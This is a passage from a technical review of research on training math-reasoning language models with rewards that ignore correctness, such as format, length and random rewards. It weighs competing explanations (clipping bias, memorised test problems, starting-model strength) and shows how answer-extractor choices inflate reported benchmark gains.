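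The size of the gain on Minerva also depends on how the untrained model is measured. Xin and colleagues report that correctness training raised the model's score from 7.4% to 17.3%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 17.3% before any training. Part of the discrepancy may come from scoring, since Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 30–35% for versions of the same model that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. But much of the improvement on Minerva may have been ability that a better prompt would have revealed without training.

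### Transfer to science and code

Xin and colleagues trained the models only on mathematical problems but also tested them on other tasks. Training with the combined format and length reward, with a turning point of 0.8, gave an average score of 47.5%, compared with 37.8% for training with the correctness reward.

Nearly all of this lead comes from one test, CruxEval, in which the model predicts the output of a short program. The combined reward raised the model's score on this test from 27.5% to 57.6%, while training on correctness lowered it to 20.9%. Without CruxEval, the average is 44.1% for format and length, 43.4% for correctness and 46.0% for format alone.

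On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions with four options each, the untrained model scored 24.2%, roughly what guessing would give. Training on format and length rewards raised this to 29.8%, about ten more right answers than guessing would produce on average, which is still within the range of chance. The gain on CruxEval is too large to be chance, but without format scores for that test, it is hard to say whether the model got better at tracing programs or at stating its predictions in the required form.

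### Changes in response length

Under all three rewards, responses got shorter over the first 30 steps as the model dropped redundant material. Between steps 30 and 100, responses got longer again under the combined reward, while those from the models trained on correctness or format alone got longer only briefly before shortening again. In the final stage of training on DeepScaleR, responses under the combined reward grew by 14.0% on average, and average accuracy improved by 10.5%.

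Xin and colleagues interpret the growth as deeper reasoning. On MATH500, training on the combined reward worked better than training on correctness at every difficulty level, and the growth was greatest on hard problems. The model also used more words associated with checking and changing course, such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively". In the coin problem described earlier, the model trained on format and length tried each candidate and boxed the correct answer, 203, while the model trained on correctness got it wrong.

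This evidence is suggestive at best. The length reward rises with response length up to the turning point, so responses would get longer whether or not the extra text helped. The coin problem is a single chosen example. The list of reflective words also includes "but", "since" and "step", which are common in any long solution. Xin and colleagues themselves observe that more reflective language does not necessarily improve performance.

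Across the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested, longer responses were more often wrong, even when they finished well before the token limit. Hard problems tend to produce both long responses and errors, so this correlation doesn't show that length causes errors, and a trainer can't use it to decide how long responses should be. An experiment that held the problems fixed and varied only the length of the working would be more informative.

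### Did training add new abilities?

The untrained model could already solve most of the test problems if it had enough attempts. Xin and colleagues sampled 64 responses per problem and calculated pass@64, the share of problems with at least one correct response:

| Test | No training | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
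| AMC 2023 | 92.8 | 90.4 | 91.6 | 92.8 |
| MATH500 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 94.0 | 94.4 |

They conclude that none of the rewards gave the model new knowledge. On this view, training makes the model more likely to produce on its first attempt a solution it would otherwise produce only occasionally. This would explain how a reward can work without information about the right answer, since correct solutions are already among the samples and the reward only has to favour them.

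The MATH500 and AMC 2023 results show little about new abilities, because the untrained model already scored close to the maximum. AIME 2024 left more room for improvement. The model trained on correctness solved 22 problems there, compared with 19 for the untrained model and 20 for each model trained on a surrogate reward. A difference of three problems is too small to establish or rule out that correctness training extended the range of problems the model could solve. Memorisation also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that has seen a problem before may well recover the answer at least once in 64 attempts.

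### Filtering the model's own responses

A comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses token by token, helps separate the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm. Xin and colleagues tried an offline version, which trained the model on reference solutions, and an online version, which repeatedly sampled the model's own responses and trained it on those with a valid format, without checking whether they were correct. To evaluate the models on MATH500, Xin and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 0.6 instead of decoding greedily.

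| Share of responses (%) | No training | Offline fine-tuning | Online fine-tuning | GRPO, format only | GRPO, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 61.7 | 51.3 | 71.3 | 70.1 | 74.0 |
| Valid format | 87.3 | 88.7 | 95.0 | 96.3 | 95.0 |

Online fine-tuning did about as well as format-only GRPO, so the gain doesn't depend on the details of reinforcement learning. Offline fine-tuning lowered the model's score by 10 points, even though it used correct solutions. This may be because imitating unfamiliar solutions disrupted methods that worked for the model. Xin and colleagues attribute the difference to online sampling, which adapts to the model's current output.

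If only well-formed answers can count as correct, the table implies that 70.7% (61.7/87.3) of the untrained model's well-formed responses were correct. Discarding malformed responses and sampling again would therefore give an accuracy of about 70.7%, or somewhat less if hard problems produced most of the malformed responses. Format-only GRPO reached 70.1% and online fine-tuning 71.3%, so both had roughly the same effect as resampling. Correctness training reached 74.0%, which suggests that checking answers taught the model something that filtering by format did not.

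### The claim of "over 90%"

Xin and colleagues state that format and length achieve more than 90% of the performance of training on true answers, and sometimes exceed it. This figure compares final scores, so it gives the method credit for what the model could do beforehand. Let $b$ be the score before training, $c$ the score after correctness training and $s$ the score after surrogate training. The two ways of making the comparison are

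$$\frac{s}{c} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{s-b}{c-b}.$$

If a model scores 60 before training, 70 after training with a correctness reward, and 65 after training with a surrogate reward, surrogate training yields 93% of the final score but only 50% of the gain. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already has 69% of the score it reaches after correctness training.

The claim still holds for this model under the new measure. Format alone gives 91% of the gain on the main tests, and the combined reward gives 123%. For the other models, the combined reward gives less than 90% of the gain, with about 88% for the Mistral model, 85% for the Llama-based model and 78% for the Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. These are still large shares for a method that needs no reference answers. The largest model has the lowest share, but one comparison isn't enough to conclude that the method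 gets worse with scale.

Measuring a format reward by its share of the gain can also make it look more effective than it is, if the starting score is low only because the model fails to present its answers properly. The clearest example is a DeepSeekMath model that started at 1.0% on MATH500 in Xin and colleagues' tests. *DeepSeekMath* reports 36.2% on the full MATH test for the 7-billion-parameter base model, using prompts that contained worked examples. Most of the rise from 1.0% to the thirties is therefore not new mathematical ability.

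### Which models can learn this way?

Xin and colleagues say their method works only if the base model already has strong latent ability on the task, and they expect limited gains otherwise. The models from outside the Qwen family are not a very strong test of this condition, because most of them had also been trained extensively on mathematics.

The Llama-based model is OctoThinker, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built to make Llama respond better to reinforcement learning. They continued Llama's pretraining on about 220 billion more tokens, most of them mathematical. For the 8-billion-parameter version trained on a mix of long and short worked solutions, this raised the MATH500 score from 20.8% to 42.6% before any reinforcement learning. The Mistral model, Mathstral, is also more than a plain base model, because Mistral AI had already trained it to follow instructions. Mistral AI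 reports a score of 56.6% on MATH.

An ordinary Llama model behaves differently. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on mathematics problems, its responses typically opened with an empty box and then repeated themselves up to the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely improved, and on one test of school-level problems they fell. Qwen2.5-3B improved substantially under the same procedure. A checker that looks only for a box would reward an empty one, although Xin and colleagues' checker would reject it.

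An improvement doesn't prove that the reward contained useful information about correctness, even on a capable model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports strong gains in certain models from rewards that are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the right answer.

Other rewards that need no reference answers have given similar results. *SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of a model's reasoning and reports an average relative improvement of 11.9% on four mathematics tests with GRPO, compared with 11.1% for training on reference answers. The starting average was about 64.5%, so the two methods finished roughly half a point apart. With Proximal Policy Optimization, the gap was about 0.2 points. Gaps this small are safer to read as a tie than as a win for the structural reward.

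*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examines rewards based on a model's confidence in its own responses, or on agreement among several of them. It finds that all such rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps when the model's favoured answers tend to be right and hurts when they tend to be wrong. Accuracy rose and then fell under every method tested, and the timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model.

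A format reward saturates, so it need not collapse in the same way, but its success also depends on the starting model. He and colleagues propose using the step at which a model collapses under a label-free reward to quickly estimate how much it would gain from reinforcement learning. For a format reward, a trainer could instead label a small sample of problems and check how often the base model's well-formed responses are correct.

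## Why can rewards that ignore correctness raise scores?

A format reward at least favours responses that finish and state an answer, but Shao and colleagues also tried rewards with no useful link to correctness, including one decided by coin toss. The coin-toss reward raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Later papers disagree about why, and the main explanations are a bias in the GRPO training algorithm that strengthens the model's existing habits, the model's memorisation of test problems, and the strength of the starting model.

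### Coin tosses and wrong labels

The runs differed only in their reward. Each used GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems, with 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty. The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, and the table gives the gains after 300 steps.

| Reward | A response scores 1 if | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | its answer matches the reference | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
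| Wrong labels | its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a box that isn't empty | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why wrong labels might help. First, many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reasoning behind them is largely sound. Second, a response can match a label only if the extractor finds an answer in it, so the wrong-label reward is partly a format reward. Neither reason applies to random rewards, so most later work focuses on them.

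Rewarding responses at random with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, instead of 0.5, also led to gains of 15–20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one problem in each batch of 64 has any rewarded response, and the responses to the other problems provide no training signal. At a probability of 0, the model did not change, as the GRPO formula implies.

The gains were smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, rewarding true answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

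These gains also mostly failed to appear in other model families. Scores for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed roughly flat with coin-toss rewards and wrong labels, and improved substantially only with true answers. Meta's Llama 3 models improved little or got worse. Wu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and found the same contrast, with large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and little or no benefit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

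### Does clipping amplify old habits?

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards penalise correct responses as often as they reinforce them. If most of the rewarded responses are correct, so are most of the penalised ones, which means that the rewarded responses being mostly correct can't explain why scores rise. Suppose the tosses give the four responses to the coin problem rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1, and the next set of tosses is just as likely to reverse them, so the average push on every token is zero.

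Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping rule upsets this balance. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. At first $\rho$ is 1, but their set-up makes eight updates on each batch of responses, so $\rho$ drifts. With a clipping threshold of 0.2, the rule works as follows:

1. If the advantage is positive, the update raises the token's probability until $\rho$ passes 1.2, and then stops.
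2. If the advantage is negative, the update lowers the probability until $\rho$ falls below 0.8, and then stops.
3. Between 0.8 and 1.2 both kinds of update operate, and under coin tosses they cancel on average.
4. Above 1.2 only the downward updates remain. Below 0.8 only the upward ones do.

The average push on a token is therefore

$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

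where $\nabla\rho$ is the direction that makes the token more probable and $\mu$ is half the average size of an advantage.

If a token has a probability of 0.02, the downward push starts when that probability rises above 0.024, so a rare token can't easily become common. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the threshold would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. That token can only receive the upward push, which starts if its probability falls below 0.68. Over many updates, this asymmetry should concentrate the policy on whatever it already tends to write. The strength of the effect depends on how often tokens cross these thresholds, because the push is zero between them.

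Whether this concentration helps depends on the habit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and made up the output. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses in ordinary prose. Most of the rewards raised the share of responses with code to around 90% within 15 training steps. Random rewards raised it more slowly, but it eventually reached 95.6%.

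Shao and colleagues also sorted the test problems by whether the model used code before and after 150 steps of training. Under the format reward, the model solved 110 more problems than before, and about 83 of these came from problems where it switched from prose to code. When rewarded for correct answers, it solved 144 more, but only about 36 came from such switches. The largest share, about 62, came from problems where it used prose both times and got better at solving them.

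Direct interventions support the link between code and accuracy. When the researchers made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every response with a sentence about using Python, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. The same opening cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they changed the format reward to require a boxed response without the word "python", the gain from that reward disappeared. Under the same ban, the wrong-label reward still raised MATH-500 scores as much as before, so code cannot be the only useful habit. Another candidate is repeating text less.

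OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo 2 fine-tuned on example responses, usually wrote code, even though it was less accurate when it did. Code appeared in 98% of its responses, and it was right in 21% of those, compared with 40% of the responses without code. The format reward alone lowered its score, but with the ban on Python it gained 8.9 points.

The evidence that clipping causes the amplification is weaker. Shao and colleagues removed clipping by deleting it from the training code, enlarging the update batch, or reducing the number of responses collected at a time. The last two methods leave one update per batch, so $\rho$ stays at 1. None of these runs reproduced the rise in code use or accuracy over 650 steps. However, further runs with the clipping code deleted were erratic, and some reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the abstract of their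 first version, from June 2025, but made clipping the main explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

### Did the model remember the tests?

One piece of evidence for memorisation is the completion test described earlier, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of the text. Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the same test, and it completed 3.8%. Qwen's continuations contained the right answer for 53.6% of the truncated problems, and Llama's for 2.4%. With only the first 40% of the text, Qwen still answered 41.2% correctly. On the newer LiveMathBench problems, Qwen's score with 60% of the text was 2.0%, close to Llama's 1.0%.

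Memorised problems don't prove that random rewards work by retrieving them. To test that, Wu and colleagues needed problems the model could not have seen. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps from random integers, fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often have many decimal places, so an exact match would almost never occur. The correctness reward therefore gives partial credit for an answer $a$ when the reference is $b$:

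$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 to a problem whose answer is 100 scores about 0.75.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on another 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the untrained model's best-of-16 score. This is some evidence that checking answers can extend a model's abilities, in contrast to the pass@64 results of Xin and colleagues. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model learning the answer format. These gains mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Reversing the correctness reward quickly ruined performance.

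Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not general mathematical strength, explains the effect of random rewards on MATH-500. Their comparison with long arithmetic doesn't fully isolate contamination, because arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways. Competition problems often allow several approaches, and a model can improve by choosing a better one. Evaluating an expression offers much less choice, so even a model that had memorised no problems might gain less on arithmetic from a change in approach.

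The contamination and clipping explanations are partly compatible. Wu and colleagues also use the clipping argument, but in their version the high-probability tokens are those of a memorised answer. On MATH-500 the model already assigns these tokens high probability, whereas on ten-step arithmetic a typical token has a probability of about 0.5 and stays inside the clipping band. Clipping would then reinforce tokens that are already probable, and memorisation would determine which tokens those are.

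Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the network. They first measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. As Qwen trained on wrong labels for 150 steps, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, problem included, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the split in Qwen as a sign that the model takes a shortcut from a familiar problem straight to a stored answer, and that it has become somewhat worse at modelling ordinary text.

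To locate the retrieval shortcut, researchers copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked whether the correct answers returned. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They therefore identify layers 18–20 as the trigger for retrieval. Resetting part of these layers to its weights from before training reduced accuracy on the "leaked" MATH-500 problems from 98% to 86%, but left accuracy on LiveMathBench at 70%.

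The definition of a leaked problem weakens this result. Yan and colleagues count a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include a problem the model solved because it switched to code or started boxing its answer. The untrained model also scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 problems in the reset experiment, so it could probably already solve many of them.

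A more selective experiment better indicates the size of the effect. Yan and colleagues trained a detector for memorised problems and halved the activations of 50 neurons in layer 19 only when the detector fired. Among 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, it fired on 79, and the intervention removed 19 of the successes, equivalent to 3.8 points on MATH-500. The detector did not fire on any problem from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The experiment directly ties only a small part of the gain to memory, although it may miss some retrieval because the intervention only halves the activations.

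Some improvement also remained on LiveMathBench. The model improved on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues think the likely causes are tidier answers and abilities the model already had.

### Does starting strength matter more?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin toss, using the same problems, learning rate, group size and clipping threshold as Shao and colleagues. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

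They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. This calculation is less decisive than the experiments because it compares only average sizes. When rewards are coin tosses, the unclipped part points in random directions, so its contributions largely cancel and their total grows with the square root of the number of updates. The total of a steady correction grows in proportion to the number of updates, so it would overtake a random signal 17 times its size after about 300 updates. A small bias could therefore still matter over a long run.

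Entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different responses, consistently fell with clipping and rose without it. As entropy fell, the model became more confident. But accuracy improved in some runs with clipping and some without, so greater confidence can't be producing the gains.

Chen and colleagues propose that the starting model's accuracy on the training problems matters more. If $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct, a correctness reward gives the correct ones a combined lead over the group average of $n(1 - n/G)$. Coin tosses give them no lead on average, so the expected loss is

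$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}.$$

For a group of 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. A strong model therefore loses less when trained without true rewards, and its accuracy should fluctuate less during training. For models that are right more than half the time, the analysis also shows that a smaller share of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers.

The experiments broadly fit this explanation. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, started at 65.6% on MATH-500. It improved with clipping, and without clipping it reached 76.6% within 100 steps before training broke down around step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. When Chen and colleagues trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions instead, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without improving much, while the stronger QwQ-32B improved early in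 training.

But the formula explains only why a strong model suffers less from random rewards, not why it improves. It is also symmetrical, so a model with 2 correct responses out of 16 loses the same 1.75 as one with 14. The distilled Llama model does not settle the question of contamination either, because Chen and colleagues state that both its base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen model is more informative because it is potentially contaminated too but responds weakly, which suggests that memorised problems are not enough to raise scores.

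Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2-1124-7B to track how the effect develops. They gave each checkpoint 500 steps of reinforcement learning on synthetic arithmetic word problems, with either true or random rewards. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward raised accuracy by more than about half a point on average. By the end of pretraining, at 3,896 billion tokens, true rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points from 2.5%, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3 points.

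The next stage, mid-training, uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of data. After only 5 billion tokens of mid-training, accuracy before reinforcement learning was 13.5%, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the others ended far lower. The effect also varied across twelve mid-training checkpoints, with an average change that ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three.

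Mao and colleagues describe these differences in terms of reachability, the performance that further training can bring out of a model under stated limits:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \mathbb{E}\big[\,J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\,\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting checkpoint, $B$ is the training budget, $\mathfrak{A}$ is the set of permitted training procedures and $J$ is accuracy on the task. The formula gives the highest average accuracy that any permitted procedure achieves. A model's current score can be a poor guide to this value. For example, two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with true rewards.

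Random rewards are useful for measuring reachability because they carry no information about which answers are right. Mao and colleagues prove that if each reward is an independent coin toss, and nothing else in training depends on the answer checker, swapping in a different checker does not change the distribution of training runs. Any average gain must then come from the model, the prompts and the update rule. The proof doesn't cover picking the best of several runs, because that requires checking answers, so average scores are safer to rely on than the best run's score.

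Their most direct challenge to Chen and colleagues is an experiment that trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from the start of mid-training, on the same responses with the same coin tosses. If only response quality mattered, the two should have improved about equally. The table shows the average gain in points over 16 runs.

| Source of the responses | End-of-pretraining model | Start-of-mid-training model |
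|---|---|---|
| End-of-pretraining model | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Start-of-mid-training model | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more in both rows. The difference in the first row is less reliable, because a single run that ended at 80.0% accounts for nearly all of the 4.5 points. The difference in the second row doesn't depend on one run.

The prompt also matters. Mao and colleagues trained another mid-training checkpoint, which started at 20.5% accuracy, on prompts with random tokens in place of the problem. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and finish with the answer on a marked line, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version contained a problem, so the model can't have practised on the training problems. It may have learned to respond to the instruction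 more reliably. Mao and colleagues accept that the change could be superficial, such as a better way of selecting its output.

They also summarise an experiment by Clay and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematical. When the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of general conversations, the model barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC.

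### Which results really conflict?

The clearest conflict is over clipping. Shao and colleagues found reliable gains only with clipping, while Chen and colleagues found gains more often without it, using the same model and nearly the same settings. The two groups used different training software and prompts, and either difference could matter for a model this sensitive to its prompt. Both groups saw some unclipped runs improve, so clipping isn't necessary for a gain, but it's still unclear whether clipping makes one more likely.

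The Llama results differ mainly because the studies used different models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% on MATH-500, far below the distilled version, and had not learned from DeepSeek-R1's long solutions. The OLMo set-ups also differed, with Shao and colleagues training the released OLMo 2 model on competition mathematics and Mao and colleagues training intermediate checkpoints on easier problems. Since most of the mid-training checkpoints gained less than 10 points on average, a flat result for the released model is not surprising.

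The two sets of experiments on fresh problems agree less well. Random rewards gave no dependable gain on Wu and colleagues' arithmetic expressions, but gave some large gains on Mao and colleagues' word problems. The models, problems and number of runs all differ, so both results can be right. Together they are evidence against the general claim that random rewards help only by making models retrieve memorised answers, though memorised answers may still account for part of the Qwen gain on MATH-500.

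### What to expect from a format reward on a new model

A format reward, unlike a random one, provides information until every response passes the format check. All the explanations therefore allow for an early gain from better-formatted answers. They differ on when accuracy should improve beyond that.

| Explanation | What to measure before training | When a format reward should help |
|---|---|---|
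| Amplified habits | Accuracy of the model's most common approach compared with its alternatives | The common approach is also the more accurate one |
| Memorised tests | Completion of truncated test problems | The test problems are old and public, with little gain on new ones |
| Current accuracy | Share of correct responses to the training problems | The model already solves most of them |
| Reachability | Gains in short trial runs with several random seeds | The model has learned the skill but does not yet use it reliably |

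For format rewards, the habit explanation has the most direct support, because the gain disappeared when Shao and colleagues changed the habit. The format reward could favour code directly, without clipping, if responses with code are more likely to end in a box. Memorisation can't fully explain the gains from format rewards, because Xin and colleagues' format-trained model found 34 extra answers on the less exposed tests.

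Current accuracy seems to be the weakest predictor of how much a model will gain from these rewards. OLMo checkpoints with low scores sometimes gained a great deal, and checkpoints with equal scores responded very differently. A short training trial is more informative, but it takes more compute than testing the untrained model, and results vary between runs, so a single trial could easily mislead.

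### Comparing a surrogate with a coin toss

If random rewards can add 21 points, a gain of that size over the untrained model is weak evidence that a surrogate reward itself helped. A better comparison is a second run with the same model, prompts, update rule and number of steps, but with random rewards. Shao and colleagues recommend this kind of control, along with tests on several model families.

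Whether the format reward beats the coin-toss control depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, the model trained on the format reward scored 71.4% on MATH-500, and the model trained on coin tosses scored 65.0%. When training ended at 300 steps, the gains imply scores of 63.2% for the format reward and 70.8% for the coin toss. A trainer who chose the stopping point after seeing the results could support either conclusion, so researchers need to fix the number of steps in advance. They also need to run each reward with several seeds, because Mao and colleagues saw identical set-ups end more than 40 points apart.

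Testing other model families matters because a control's result on one model depends on how that model already behaves. A reward that encourages code would look excellent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and harmful on OLMo2-7B-SFT. The random-reward control can also be too easy to beat. On a Llama model that random rewards make worse, a surrogate with no effect would still beat the control, so the comparison also needs the model before RL.

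The untrained model also needs a good prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat worked examples in the prompt, which require no training. Hochlehnert and colleagues got 64.3% from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about a point more than Shao and colleagues' model scored after 300 steps of training on format.

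## How much of a gain is only a change in answer format?

An answer extractor can miss a right answer, as it did with response C in the coin example, so training that moves answers to the expected place can raise a score without improving the answers. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, this effect accounted for about four-fifths of the gains measured with several public extractors for a group of 7-billion-parameter models, but almost none of the gain for one larger model.

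### How an extractor marks a right answer wrong

Evaluators can mark multiple-choice questions without an extractor by comparing the probabilities the model gives each option. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes this as the standard method for models that have only been pretrained, which can't always answer in a clean format. For models with further training, the standard since about 2024 has been to let the model write a response and then extract the answer. This is closer to real use, but it introduced formatting bugs.

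A simple extractor searches the response for the last `\boxed{`, counts braces until it finds the matching closing brace, and returns the text inside, or nothing if there is no box. Other extractors look for a line such as "Answer: B", or try several patterns in turn.

Extractors can produce strange results on text they were not written for. The one from Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open training project, returns the whole response when it finds no boxed answer. If the scorer then checks only the first character, it counts a response that begins with "Answer" as choosing option A.

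Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The question asks for a runner's average speed, and the correct option is B, 5 m/s. The base model Qwen2.5-7B's response ends with a sentence giving B as the correct answer. The response from a version trained with reinforcement learning ends with B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marks the first response wrong and the second right.

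### Scoring the same responses twice

Lyu measured how much this matters by scoring stored responses with two extractors. The study compared released base models with versions that other groups had trained from them using only reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The main study included seven such pairs, four of which showed a clear gain on the tests of interest. The trained models in those four pairs all come from one research group's SimpleRL releases, mostly from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which used training problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

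Lyu used 500 questions each from ARC-Challenge, the general-knowledge test MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro. Every model answered under two prompts, only one of which added a request to put the answer letter in a box. Lyu then applied extractors copied from six public code repositories. Four of these extractors can read multiple-choice answers.

For comparison, Lyu wrote an answer extractor that applies the same rules to both models' responses. It accepts a letter in a box, after "the answer is" or "Answer:", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, it counts the response as wrong.

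Let $T_e$ and $B_e$ be the accuracies of the trained model and the base model when extractor $e$ reads their responses. For a public extractor $h$, the reported gain is $T_h - B_h$. The format gain is the part of it that the fixed extractor $\omega$ doesn't find:

$$\text{format gain} = (T_h - B_h) - (T_\omega - B_\omega).$$

The format share is the format gain divided by the reported gain. On ARC-Challenge, with the prompt that asks for a box, the same responses from Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version gave these results:

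| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box or stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

With a box-only extractor, the format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points and the format share is 68%. The trained model appears to answer 153 more questions correctly, but 104 of those disappear under the fixed extractor.

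The remaining 9.8 points probably still overstate the gain. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. For 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct answer, usually because the model had written out the chosen option on its own line. When language models instead of an extractor graded the responses to a sample of 80 questions, both models scored 90%. On this test, reinforcement learning may have improved the answers little or not at all.

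### The 82% figure

To combine the results, Lyu kept only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain and enough readable answers from both models. This left 46 comparisons, each combining one model pair, test, prompt and public extractor. The average gain was 22.5 points as reported and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The pooled format share, which is the total format gain divided by the total reported gain, was 82%, with a 95% interval of 77–87%. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models or tests.

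Among responses from which the fixed extractor could read an answer, the share containing a box rose from 26.6% for the base models to 58.3% for the trained models. Truncation doesn't explain the difference, because the share also rose, from 34.7% to 81.9%, on questions where neither model reached the token limit.

The fixed extractor could have produced this result, so Lyu had two Claude models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the answer key or knowing which model wrote each one. A third Claude model settled disagreements. Their readings gave a format share of 77%. When the extractor found a letter, the readers agreed with it 98.6% of the time. Their share was lower than the extractor's because the answers the extractor missed were right more often for the trained models. No person has checked the readings, but the two estimates are close enough that the extractor's exact rules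 probably matter little.

The choice of public extractors matters much more. The two that read only boxes supplied 89% of the pooled reported gain and had format shares of 85% and 83%, compared with 56% for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. Lyu also chose to apply box-first extractors to these tests, which the extractors' own repositories don't do. The 82% therefore measures how misleading these extractors can be, and can't be subtracted from published results.

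It can still be hard to tell how much of a published gain comes from format. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports an MMLU gain of 18.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Lyu generated responses from the same pair of models with the box prompt, the gain was 31.8 points with a box-only extractor, 3.8 with the fixed extractor and −12.2 with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. Measuring how much of the published 18.6 points comes from format would require responses generated with the original prompt and sampling settings. Lyu also surveyed 18 recent releases and found that at least 13 of their 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside the training domain came from answers extracted from text.

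### Where the format share is small

On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96–97% of the readable responses contained a boxed answer both before and after training. Extractors that read only boxed answers gave almost exactly the same gains as the fixed extractor, so the change in answer format accounted for about 1% of the gain.

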